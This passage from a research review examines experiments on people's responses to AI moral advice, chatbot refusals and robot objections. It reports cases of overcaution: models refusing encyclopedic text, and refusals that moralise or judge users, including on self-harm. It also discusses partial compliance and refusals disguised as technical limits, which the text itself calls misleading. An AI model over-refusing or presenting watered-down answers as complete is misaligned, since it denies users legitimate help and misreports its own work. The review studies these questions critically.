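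Meincke and colleagues also tested how knowing the source affects people's judgment of the advice. They took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist and gave GPT-4 one of the columnist's replies as an example, so that the two styles would match. They divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4 per cent of cases. The second group read both replies, correctly labelled, and found the AI's more useful in 46.8 per cent of cases. The third group read the replies without labels and found the AI's more useful in 53.7 per cent of cases.

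Knowing the source lowered the share of people who found the AI's reply more useful from 53.7 to 46.8 per cent, a modest drop given that the AI was compared with a columnist who writes ethical advice for a living. Those two groups read the same replies and answered the same question, so this comparison is cleaner than the rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent. That rise could reflect people losing their aversion once they see good advice, but Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the question also changed, from whose advice people would prefer to which reply was more useful.

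People can also rate a text highly without wanting to give its author authority, just as a teacher can give full marks to a pupil's essay on school discipline without wanting the pupil to run the school. Bigman and Gray's participants objected to giving machines power over people, and rating a paragraph gives nobody any power. This resolves much of the conflict between people's aversion to AI moral judgment and their high ratings of AI moral advice, but it does not explain why they then change their own answers.

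### Does it matter whose name is on the advice?

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed these arguments to 767 people who were judging trolley dilemmas (participant number from *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, a summary by the Bavarian research institute bidt), and attributed them either to ChatGPT or to a human moral advisor. Participants' answers leaned towards the side the argument took, and the influence was similar under both labels. Because ChatGPT's position changed with the wording of the question, the researchers concluded that it corrupts its users' moral judgment.

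Comparing people who read opposite arguments is a strong design. Both groups read an argument and had time to think, so extra thought alone cannot explain why their answers differed.

Few people ever have to decide whether to sacrifice someone, so *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, such as the laptop promised to the uncle. In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice on six of these dilemmas. The advice always favoured the selfish option for some participants and the considerate option for others. GPT-4o generated all of it, but half the participants read that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy".

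People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than people who read considerate advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1), but attributing the advice to him did not make it significantly more persuasive.

That result is imprecise. The estimated difference in persuasion between the two labels was about 2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, so a study of this size could have missed a label effect almost as large as the effect of the advice itself. Other experiments strengthen the case for a small label effect. None of the four studies in Wolff's 2026 dissertation found a meaningful difference in persuasion between AI and human advisors.

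*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes an experiment with 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants trusted AI advisors less than human ones, but still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when the advice was rule-based.

The label experiments also suggest that people can be moved by an advisor they believe has hardly any feelings. People credit a philosopher with a full set of feelings and ChatGPT with hardly any, yet attributing the advice to ChatGPT did not remove most of its effect. This evidence is indirect because a label changes many beliefs at once. Some participants may have found ChatGPT cold but better informed than Dr Shields, and the two impressions could have cancelled out.

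### Arguing against people's own answers

People who have not yet taken a position may be easy to influence. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) therefore had 130 people in Japan commit to a position first. Participants judged the footbridge dilemma and a switch dilemma, in which someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. They used a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate".

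An experimenter then reminded each participant of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against it. Participants read the argument aloud and judged again. The researchers counted a reversal when someone moved from "appropriate" to "inappropriate" or vice versa.

| Participants who reversed their judgment | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults (19 to 28) | 23.2% | 32.1% |
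| Older adults (65 to 83) | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| Everyone | 32.3% | 36.9% |

How firmly people held to their views did not differ significantly between the footbridge and switch dilemmas. Tamura and colleagues had thought people might hold more firmly to their view of the footbridge, where horror at pushing a man could outweigh argument. The age difference in reversals was not quite significant (p = 0.08), although older adults' ratings moved significantly further in the switch case. Older adults who reversed on the footbridge had scored lower on nearly all of ten tests of cognitive ability than those who did not.

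Age is hard to separate from familiarity with the technology, because 84 per cent of the younger participants had used a language model before, compared with 12 per cent of the older ones. But earlier use did not predict who reversed their judgment once the analysis took age into account, and neither did trust in AI. People who had been less sure of their first answer were more likely to reverse it in the switch case, and people who had found the judgment harder were more likely to reverse it in both cases.

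This suggests why AI advice can sway people who say they distrust it. A person can distrust AI in general and still be unsure what to do in the footbridge dilemma. Someone torn between two answers may need little persuasion, and may not much care where it comes from.

However, the finding on trust is weak evidence for this. In the switch case, each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of a reversal by an estimated 1.07 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.96 to 1.19). Trust scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points. At the top of the interval, a 4-point difference would double the odds (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. Tamura and colleagues also measured trust after participants had read ChatGPT's arguments, which may have changed their trust.

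A more serious problem is that every participant received a counterargument, so no group simply judged the dilemmas again. Some people give different answers when they face the same hard question twice, and anyone who first answered "somewhat inappropriate" had to move only one point to count as a reversal. People who were unsure and found the question difficult are the most likely to waver in this way, and they also reversed most often. The study therefore cannot show how many of the reversals ChatGPT's argument caused. As Tamura and colleagues acknowledge, it also cannot show whether it mattered that the counterarguments came from an AI, because no group read counterarguments from a human.

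Wolff's fourth study partly fills both gaps. Participants made a decision, received advice from an AI or a human, and decided again. They were much more likely to change their decision when the advice opposed their first choice. Reconsideration alone would not produce that pattern, because it should lead people to change their minds regardless of the advice. AI and human advice again had comparable effects.

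### Do the changes last?

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's influence on moral judgments lasts after the conversation ends. They set up two versions of GPT-4o, one that always reasoned from rule-based principles and one that always reasoned as a utilitarian. In the first experiment, 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, each participant discussed every dilemma with one of the two models, assigned at random, and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 on their own once more.

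The researchers scored the answers with a method called process dissociation, which measures utilitarian and rule-based leanings separately. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the best total result, so a utilitarian would accept it and a rule-based judge would reject it. In the other ten, the act would do too little good to justify the harm, so both would reject it. If P is the proportion of acts a person rejects when the harm would pay off, and N is the proportion they reject when it would not, the two scores are:

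U = N − P

D = P / (1 − U)

U, the utilitarian score, measures how much consequences change a person's answers. D, the rule-based score, measures how often the person rejects harm when consequences don't decide the answer. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harmful actions that do more harm than good, and six of the ten that do more good than harm, has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. A person can therefore score high on both, and one score can rise while the other stays the same.

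Each model moved people towards its own theory. Immediately after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based model scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on D than those who had talked to the utilitarian model, who scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on U. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 on D and 0.73 on U.

The gap in rule-based scores had shrunk by about two-fifths, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight. The drop in utilitarian scores among people who had used the utilitarian model was not statistically significant. The experiment also cannot show that participants had adopted a theory rather than a set of answers, because they judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and some may have remembered the answers they gave after the discussion.

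Everyone in the first experiment used AI, so it could not measure how far people's scores would have drifted without it. But the two groups reconsidered the same dilemmas and moved in different directions, so drift alone does not explain the difference between them. The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, people who had used the rule-based model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on D and 0.75 lower on U. People who had used the utilitarian model scored 0.67 higher on U and about the same on D.

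Myers and Everett had documented distrust of utilitarian advisors, but the utilitarian model in Lyu and colleagues' study evidently still influenced people, about as much as the rule-based model did. The format may have helped, since participants who can ask questions and raise objections might be easier to persuade than those who read a fixed paragraph.

Participants in the second experiment also gave their views on 11 policies that the models had not discussed, such as legalising euthanasia and making vaccination compulsory. People whose rule-based scores were higher after talking to the rule-based model were less inclined to vote for each of the 11. Lyu and colleagues think that rule-based reasoning makes people wary of actively supporting something that might be wrong, so they prefer to leave things as they are. Higher utilitarian scores had no consistent link with support. These estimates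 come from mediation analysis and have the same weakness as Bigman and Gray's, because the researchers randomly assigned which model people talked to but not their moral leanings.

### Are people persuaded by the reasons?

If the named source of the advice matters so little, people are probably responding to the arguments. The second study by Landes and colleagues seems to support this. In it, 490 people asked questions of GPT-4o, which was presented to them as "AdviceAI". The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless replies. For example, when one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it suggested daily sessions of interpretive dance.

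After these exchanges, participants rated the useless version of AdviceAI 71 points lower for quality than the useful one, on a 100-point scale. Both versions then gave the same sensible paragraph about a dilemma that participants had already judged. When the paragraph favoured the selfish option, participants moved about 18 points towards selfishness, whether AdviceAI had previously been helpful or absurd.

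The third study complicates that conclusion. Landes and colleagues gave 663 people selfish advice on the same kind of dilemma, with one of three justifications. The first gave good reasons, such as what the seller could do with an extra $100. The second recommended the sale to the stranger and only restated the facts. The third gave ridiculous reasons, including a prediction by "mythical fortune-telling squirrels". The ridiculous reasons moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option. The advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards it, and good reasons did not move them significantly further.

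In a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people, Krügel and colleagues compared advice on a sacrificial dilemma with and without an ethical justification (*Justification optional*, 2026). People did not accept the justified advice more readily, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough". On this account, readers check advice for obvious nonsense and, if they find none, give it some weight. This would explain why AdviceAI's bad record made no difference, since readers were checking only the paragraph in front of them and found nothing obviously wrong with it.

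But people may also have supplied the reasons themselves. The version without reasons mentioned both prices, and it is obvious why $300 is better than $200. A recommendation to take the higher offer could remind people of an argument they already understood, so they would be responding to a reason rather than deferring. A better test would use a dilemma in which the best argument is hard to think of. If including good reasons still made the advice no more persuasive, deference would be the more likely explanation.

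Polished writing probably contributes more to the high ratings than to the influence. In the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. About 70 per cent of participants said the two sets differed in word choice, and the same proportion mentioned length. Style probably does not fully explain even the ratings, because Meincke and colleagues matched the AI's style to the columnist's, and people who saw no labels still chose the AI slightly more than half the time. Higher ratings also do not always bring more influence. In the third study by Landes and colleagues, people rated AdviceAI higher for quality when it gave good reasons than when it gave none, but they were not significantly more persuaded.

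### Do people notice the influence?

People who do not realise that advice has affected them have no reason to revise their opinion of the advisor. In the 2023 trolley experiment, 80 per cent of participants said the argument had not influenced their answer, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* Krügel and colleagues take this as a sign that people underestimate how susceptible they are.

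The 80 per cent figure does not prove this by itself, because most of those people could have been right. Advice can shift a group's average answer by changing the minds of a minority. In the counterargument study, for example, about two-thirds of participants kept their original position on each dilemma.

The third study by Landes and colleagues provides better evidence. After answering, participants rated their agreement that they would have given the same answer whatever AdviceAI had recommended. Agreement was almost the same in all three groups, although sensible-looking advice had pulled people towards the selfish option and the squirrel advice had pushed them away from it. When AdviceAI gave good reasons, participants were also more likely to say that its reasons had made them rethink, even though good reasons had not moved them significantly further than no reasons. People's reports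 seem to reflect what they think should influence them more than what actually did.

Stated distrust may still protect people by keeping them from asking AI for moral advice. Participants in these experiments read the advice because a researcher gave it to them. Many would never have looked for it, judging by how few of Meincke and colleagues' participants chose an AI before seeing any advice. People who consult a chatbot have probably set aside some of that reluctance. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, argue that anyone who describes a family quarrel to a chatbot and asks "Was I wrong?" is already treating it as able to judge.

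## How do people interpret an AI's refusal?

Someone who asks a chatbot "Was I wrong?" invites a moral judgment, but someone who asks it to write a letter may get one uninvited if the chatbot declines. People can ignore unwelcome advice, whereas a refusal leaves them without the thing they asked for, so they may resent it even when they don't object to the reason.

### "I can't" and "I shouldn't"

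Researchers often call a refusal technical when the AI lacks an ability, such as access to today's train times, and ethical when it treats the request as wrong. The usual wording, "I can't help with that," could mean either.

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) compared how users react to technical and ethical refusals. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see replies from two language models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a program on 3,500 hand-labelled replies to recognise each type of refusal, then ran it on nearly 50,000 comparisons. Ordinary replies won 36 per cent of the time, technical refusals 16 per cent and ethical refusals 8 per cent. When the other model gave an ordinary reply, technical refusals won 13 per cent of the time and ethical refusals 4 per cent.

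Pasch suggests that people take a technical refusal as a fact about the machine but feel judged by an ethical one. The two types of refusal also follow different requests, so part of the difference in how people react may reflect how good the other model's answer was. If one model has no access to train times, its rival probably has none either and can offer only a vague or invented answer. But when one model declines to write a cruel joke, a rival that writes it gives the user what they wanted.

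Refusals fared better when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the reply was detailed and addressed the user's request. Voters in the Arena thus seem to object less to a refusal that looks warranted. Most people don't see another model's reply alongside a refusal, as these voters did, but they can easily switch models. *User preferences for large language model refusals* concludes that strict moderation by the leading companies lets lower-quality open-source models compete for risky requests.

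### Four readings of one refusal

Suppose again that a chatbot declines to tell a landlord falsely that his tenant has lost her job. The tenant could take this as a malfunction, a company rule, censorship or a moral stance. Each reading requires different beliefs about the chatbot's mind:

| Reading | What the tenant thinks happened | Agency the AI needs | Experience the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
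| Malfunction | A crude filter reacted to a keyword | Hardly any | None |
| Company rule | The developer forbids help with false statements | Enough to recognise the request and apply the rule | None |
| Censorship | A company or government wants to stop her saying this | The same, as the intention belongs to the humans in charge | None |
| Moral stance | The chatbot judged the lie to be wrong | Enough to understand the lie, tell right from wrong and choose to decline | None for a follower of Kant; for a follower of Hume, enough to care about the landlord |

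The table shows what each reading of a refusal implies, but no survey has tested it. Based on the table, people who think a chatbot is clever but doubt that it knows right from wrong should be more likely than others to interpret a refusal as a company rule rather than a moral stance. A genuine technical refusal also requires a little agency, because an AI has to keep track of what it doesn't know to report its own limits.

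How the tenant interprets the refusal probably affects what she does next. If she thinks the chatbot malfunctioned, it makes sense to reword the request. If she suspects a company rule, she may try another company's chatbot, and if she suspects censorship, she may be angry with the people behind it. Only a refusal she sees as a moral judgment gives her much reason to argue with the chatbot or reconsider the lie.

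Some refusals do come from company rules. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text about 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent across models. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began refusing far more material about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused topics that are politically sensitive in China at high rates, while OpenAI's models did not.

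Dai and colleagues could detect these changes from outside but could not establish their causes. Still, refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article that the same model would have repeated a month earlier hardly looks like a moral stance, so a user can reasonably suspect a company rule or censorship.

A refusal can also reflect both a rule and a stance. A nurse who won't discuss a patient's records is following a hospital rule, and she may also believe in it. Developers train models to follow company policies, and the models then give ethical reasons for refusing. Whether such a refusal reflects a rule or a stance depends on whether a judgment that somebody else instilled can be one's own, a question that also arises about people's upbringing.

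### Most refusals sound moral

Chatbots mostly give ethical reasons for refusing requests. Li, Wang and colleagues (*You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 language models and sorted the refusals by stated reason. Seventy per cent cited ethics, for example by calling the request harmful or illegal, 23 per cent gave no reason, 6 per cent mentioned the company's rules or the model's guidelines, and 1 per cent cited inability.

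Drawing on research into human conversation, Li and colleagues argue that different reasons for refusing place responsibility on different parties. "I'm not able to" places it on the speaker, "I'm not allowed to" on an outside authority, and "that would be wrong" on the person who asked. By this account, most of the refusals placed responsibility on the user.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92 per cent of its refusals, whereas OpenAI's older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 per cent of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4 per cent. In 55 per cent of all refusals, the model offered to help with something else, and in 39 per cent it provided a safer alternative.

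Every request in the study was harmful, so some moral language was to be expected. A less serious request, such as help with a small lie to a landlord, might draw a milder reply. But around 40 per cent of refusals about suicide and self-harm also described what the user wanted as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. Sympathetic replies could also imply a judgment, as when one model responded to a request for instructions on paralysing someone with a knife by suggesting that the user talk to a mental health professional.

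Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analyzed the language of chatbot refusals and found a similar tone. The chatbots tended to apologize and then instruct the user about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Like Li and colleagues, Zappavigna studied only what chatbots write, so the analysis can't show whether users feel lectured.

Developers' published guidance discourages lecturing. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which sets out how the company's models should behave, said refusals should be short and never preachy. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists moralising when nobody asked among the faults of an over-cautious AI. It allows Claude to decline without giving a reason, but says Claude should make clear that it is declining.

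This guidance allows ethical reasons. A model can tell a tenant, "I won't write that because it would deceive your landlord," which explains the refusal in one sentence and gives her a reason she can dispute. A paragraph on the importance of honesty tells her something she already knows. Li and colleagues counted both kinds of response as ethical refusals, so their 70 per cent figure does not measure how often models lecture.

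### What people prefer to hear

The most detailed experiment on wording is *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 480 Americans each rated eight chatbot replies. Every request looked harmless, but participants were asked to imagine either a harmless or a harmful motive for making it. For example, a participant requesting classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or might want jokes to use against particular groups.

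The chatbot either complied fully or used one of four refusal styles:

- A direct refusal declined and said no more.
- An explained refusal declined and gave a reason.
- A redirection declined but offered related information.
- Partial compliance gave a vague, general answer without mentioning that anything was missing.

Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales. Full compliance averaged 5.38 for helpfulness, 5.52 for satisfaction, 5.96 for ethical appropriateness and 5.35 for transparency. Every refusal style scored lower on all four:

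| Points below full compliance | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | 1.42 | 1.41 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Redirection | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.71 | 1.77 |
| Explained refusal | 3.08 | 2.68 | 1.45 | 1.10 |
| Direct refusal | 3.68 | 3.45 | 2.36 | 2.63 |

A refusal that gave a reason scored 0.91 points higher than a direct one for ethical appropriateness and 1.53 points higher for transparency. Partial compliance did best of the four, with less than half the penalty of a direct refusal on every measure in the table.

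However, many participants may not have recognised partial compliance as a refusal. When Zheng and colleagues asked how far the chatbot had complied, partial compliance scored only 1.34 points below full compliance, compared with 4.18 for a direct refusal. Participants also rated it as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons. The result shows that people prefer a vague answer to an open refusal, which is different from accepting that the AI has declined. Anthropic's constitution treats it as dishonest to deliberately give a watered-down answer while presenting it as a full one, so a developer that follows such a rule could not use partial compliance as tested.

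#### Does the user's motive matter?

Zheng and colleagues report that the style of the reply mattered far more than the user's motive. Style accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, and motive for 0.04 per cent. It would be odd if people thought it just as appropriate to refuse a humorist as a bigot, and a further analysis in the paper suggests that they didn't. It let the effect of each style differ with the motive, and adding up its coefficients gives these approximate ratings of ethical appropriateness:

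| Reply | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explained refusal | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 |

A harmful motive made compliance seem slightly less appropriate and a direct refusal about one point more appropriate. These opposite effects nearly cancel out, so motive seems to account for almost nothing overall.

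Zheng and colleagues instead conclude from the same analysis that people with harmful motives react more negatively to refusals. They base this on some of the individual coefficients. But the analysis can't separate the effects of the reply, the motive, and whether the reply suited the motive, because the first two determine the third. Only the combined effects are meaningful, and for satisfaction, too, they show that people with harmful motives mind open refusals less.

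Even so, participants assigned a harmful motive rated full compliance as the most appropriate reply. They were only role-playing, and their requests looked innocent. A refusal to share classic jokes looks like a malfunction to anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people react when a chatbot refuses a plainly wrong request.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied only technical refusals. They showed 599 Americans an AI's replies to 18 factual questions on subjects such as health and law. Some replies were true and some were false but plausible. Depending on the group, none, two or four were refusals, worded "I'm unable to answer that question" or something close to it. For some groups, the refusals included a reason, which was that the AI had found too little information or that the information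 conflicted.

On a five-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at about 3.8 for true answers, 3.0 for false answers and 1.2 for refusals without a reason. They rated the false answers as clearly less accurate than the true ones (about 3.1, compared with 3.9), so they did not simply mistake them for true. They preferred an answer they doubted to a refusal. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.91 when there were two refusals, but only to 1.41 when there were four, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant.

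Refusing to guess can be a matter of principle, because an AI that declines to invent an answer when it could is being honest. At the end of their study, Nahar and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that a refusal is "a sign of failure" and that it is "a sign of integrity." The averages were 2.99 and 3.03 out of 5, respectively, with responses to both items spread widely around the middle. The paper marks the integrity item as reverse-coded but doesn't make clear whether its average is from before or after the reversal. This hardly matters, because reversing 3.03 gives 2.97.

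Whether people saw refusals as failures was only weakly related to whether they saw integrity in them. In a factor analysis, the failure item loaded 0.84 on a factor for disliking refusals, while the integrity item loaded only 0.16. A person may well think that an AI ought to know the answer and still respect it for admitting that it doesn't.

Refusing did not make the AI's other answers seem more accurate, so participants apparently did not take the refusals as a sign that it was careful. The AI was not in fact careful, since it declined two questions and then got eight of the other sixteen wrong. A system that refused when unsure and was otherwise right might build a better reputation.

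Individual refusals annoyed people but didn't much affect their opinion of the system. Overall ratings, which combined qualities such as friendliness, intelligence and trustworthiness, were about the same whether the AI had refused or not. But people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher.

### When a refusal feels like rejection

A refusal may matter more to people who confide in a chatbot than to people who ask it trivia, as Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Single Turn*, a study of refusals in conversations about mental health. They surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for emotional support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

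Some of the users described refusals as though a person had turned them away. One woman felt shame when a chatbot told her a subject was inappropriate. A man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend became angry and sad when it refused to keep talking. Another user felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot refused to help during an online argument, despite knowing that "it was just the machine with safety protocols".

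That last remark is a reason not to assume that people's beliefs determine how a refusal feels. The user believed the chatbot was following a company rule, which requires no feeling and little agency, but still reacted as if an ally had changed sides. If such reactions are common, people's stated beliefs about what a chatbot is may not predict how much its refusals hurt them.

Others took the opposite view and attributed refusals to the company. One user called the bluntest refusals "corporate" because they sounded unlike the chatbot's usual voice, and said they hurt like "institutional carelessness". When the chatbot said during a discussion of a prayer that it could not break curses, the same user felt insulted and blamed Western assumptions built into the system. Someone who interprets a refusal this way can feel hurt without thinking that the machine meant anything by it.

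Several users preferred wording that attributed a refusal to the system's limitations. One praised the companion app Replika for saying that it was still learning how to talk about a topic. Such a message presents an ethical refusal as a technical one. The preference is consistent with the Arena votes, in which voters penalized technical refusals less than ethical ones. But the message is misleading if the real reason is company policy. Developers could make refusals more popular by disguising them as technical limitations, but users would then have no moral reason to consider or dispute.

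The woman who had felt ashamed still came to prefer blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because she could at least tell what was happening. She said the gentle kind was "camouflaged" and spoiled the voice she relied on. Partial compliance did well in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, but each participant saw it only once. It may do worse with people who use a chatbot every day and learn to spot it.

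Reactions can also soften with time. The man who had lost his "friend" later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. In the survey, users and professionals rated the effects of refusals in example cases on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for the first few hours and 4.07 for the longer term. Many of the cases came from news stories and online complaints, so they probably made refusals look worse than they usually are. The study interviewed only six users, so it shows what reactions are possible but not how common they are.

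### Are principled refusals surprising or insincere?

Myers and Everett found that people associate utilitarian advice with AI and are more surprised by rule-based advice when it comes from an AI. A refusal on principle looks like a rule-based judgment, so people who expect an AI to aim for the best outcome might find it surprising or suspect that the stated principle is not the real reason.

This prediction applies only when the rule and the best outcome conflict. Suppose the tenant adds that her landlord is rich and will never find out, and that without the delay she and her children will be evicted. A machine that weighed only benefits and harms might well write the message. If the chatbot still declines on the grounds that lying is wrong, she may conclude that its developer fears bad publicity and has presented a company rule as a moral objection.

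The weaker part of the prediction seems to be that the refusal would surprise the tenant. Chatbots have been refusing requests in public for years, so someone who would expect an AI to push the man off the footbridge may still expect it to decline to write a false letter. Even if the tenant were surprised, Myers and Everett's results don't establish whether surprise reduces trust in an AI more than a principled answer increases it, and she would also lose the help she wanted.

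People may suspect that an AI's refusal is insincere, whatever outcome they expect, if they believe that the AI has no values of its own or cannot feel anything for the people it claims to protect. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz make a similar argument in *Chatbot apologies*. An apology expresses remorse and takes responsibility, and they see reasons to doubt that a chatbot is the kind of agent that can do either. A user who agrees will hear "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" as a stock phrase. The same user could find "I believe this would be wrong" equally empty but mind "my developer doesn't allow this" much less, because that explanation doesn't depend on the chatbot having beliefs or feelings.

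All of this is inference, because no researchers in the refusal studies described here asked participants how much the AI could think or feel and then tested whether their answers predicted acceptance. Nahar and colleagues came closest by asking how confident the AI seemed, which is a judgment about something like a state of mind. Participants put its confidence at roughly 30 per cent when it refused. Giving a reason made occasional refusals more acceptable but did not reliably change that figure, so the reasons do not seem to have worked by making the AI look more confident.

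People want what they asked for, and this simpler explanation covers much of the evidence. Participants preferred doubtful answers to none, and rated compliance highest even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. They might be just as annoyed with a librarian who refused. None of these studies included a human who turned down the same request, so we can't tell from them how much of the annoyance comes from being refused by a machine.

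A direct test would have an AI or a human decline the same request, citing inability, an employer's rule or a moral objection. Researchers would measure participants' beliefs about the AI's mind beforehand, then record whether they reworded the request, took it elsewhere or dropped it. If moral objections seem insincere coming from something without feelings, people who see little feeling in the AI should accept its moral objection less readily than its appeal to a rule, and the difference should be smaller when a human refuses. Perceived agency could raise or lower acceptance, since a user who feels understood may reconsider or may feel caught out.

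## When do people accept warnings and moral criticism from an AI?

If a chatbot writes the tenant's false message and adds a caveat, the caveat is easy to tolerate because she has the help she wanted and can ignore the rest. If she tells a chatbot about the message afterwards and it objects, the objection is harder to accept because she would have to admit that she did something wrong.

### Caveats

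People may take practical warnings from an AI more seriously than moral ones. Telling a tenant that her landlord may ask for proof is a practical warning about what could happen to her, while telling her that he may be relying on her rent is a moral reminder of his interests. *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence* reports three studies of whether people thought an AI or a human had formed an impression of someone's behaviour. Participants were more inclined to attribute impressions of competence to an AI than impressions of morality, although in one study this held only for good behaviour. Because participants were only guessing who had made a judgment, these results don't show whether they would heed one from an AI.

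The closest experiment on whether people heed warnings tested warnings about the AI rather than from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) had people discuss a personal issue with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. As the title states, the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

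Chen and colleagues had more success with a video about how language models generate text, which made people less likely to go along with an AI's self-contradictory answers. The video may have worked better because an alert reader can spot a contradiction, whereas a flattering verdict on a family quarrel contains no obvious error.

Neither experiment shows whether the tenant would rewrite her message because a chatbot called it unfair. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot draft such messages with a moral caveat, a practical caveat or no caveat, and recording whether people sent the draft, changed it or sent nothing.

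### Robots that object to orders

Research on moral objections from machines began with robots. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues had 27 students command a small robot that could knock down three towers of drinks cans. The researchers required the students to topple at least one tower and told them that more was better. Just before the task, a second robot placed the last can on the red tower and expressed pride in its work. When a student ordered the first robot to destroy that tower, it objected that the other robot had just built it. If the student insisted, it said how hard the other robot had worked, then begged and made sobbing noises.

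Twenty students ended up having the robot knock down the red tower, and seven spared it. The two groups gave similar answers about whether the robot seemed more like a person or a machine, but differed on whether it was "supposed to" knock the tower down. Students who spared the tower rated this 3.9 out of 9, while the others rated it 7.7. About half the students thought the robot's duty to obey meant that its makers had built or programmed it to obey.

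This study is a rare test of whether beliefs about a machine's mind predict who heeds its objections. It suggests that beliefs about the machine's job may matter more, but seven people are too few to rule out a link with perceived mind. The students also answered the questions afterwards, so those who spared the tower may have decided only then that the robot was never meant to destroy it.

Later experiments examined what people think a robot should say. For *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues had 97 Americans watch someone tell a robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, and the robot had a 10, 50 or 100 per cent chance of failing. Each participant saw three such requests and chose the best of four replies to each. Of the 291 replies chosen, 132 gave only the moral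 reason and 126 gave both the moral and the practical reason. Only 13 gave the practical reason alone, and 20 gave no reason. Participants' choices hardly varied with the contents of the cup.

Some participants thought that mentioning the robot's bad aim weakened the moral point. One wrote that its throwing ability "should not be the decisive factor". Caveats could weaken a chatbot's moral criticism in the same way. If it tells the tenant that her lie is unfair and that her landlord may ask for proof, she may conclude that the real problem is getting caught.

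These preferences seem to contradict the votes on Chatbot Arena, where ethical refusals did worse than technical ones. The results probably differ because people accept moral criticism more readily when it is aimed at someone else. Arena voters had made the requests themselves, while Hanson and colleagues' participants watched a stranger try to pour coffee on someone.

Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, also studied onlookers. They showed 200 people short videos in which a worker called Riley waits for a teammate to leave the room and then asks a robot for something improper. Riley wants it to tamper with the teammate's pay code, help with cheating, join in bullying or play a prank. The robot objects in one of four styles, which participants rated from 1 to 7:

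| Style of objection | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal and polite, with reference to rules | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Friendly and informal | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Vague hint | 4.05 | 5.14 |

Participants preferred a robot that objected openly over one that was chummy or only hinted at its objection. They found all four styles, even the blunt one, slightly too polite for the offence. Onlookers evidently don't mind a machine criticising somebody else, but the person being criticised might have rated the replies differently.

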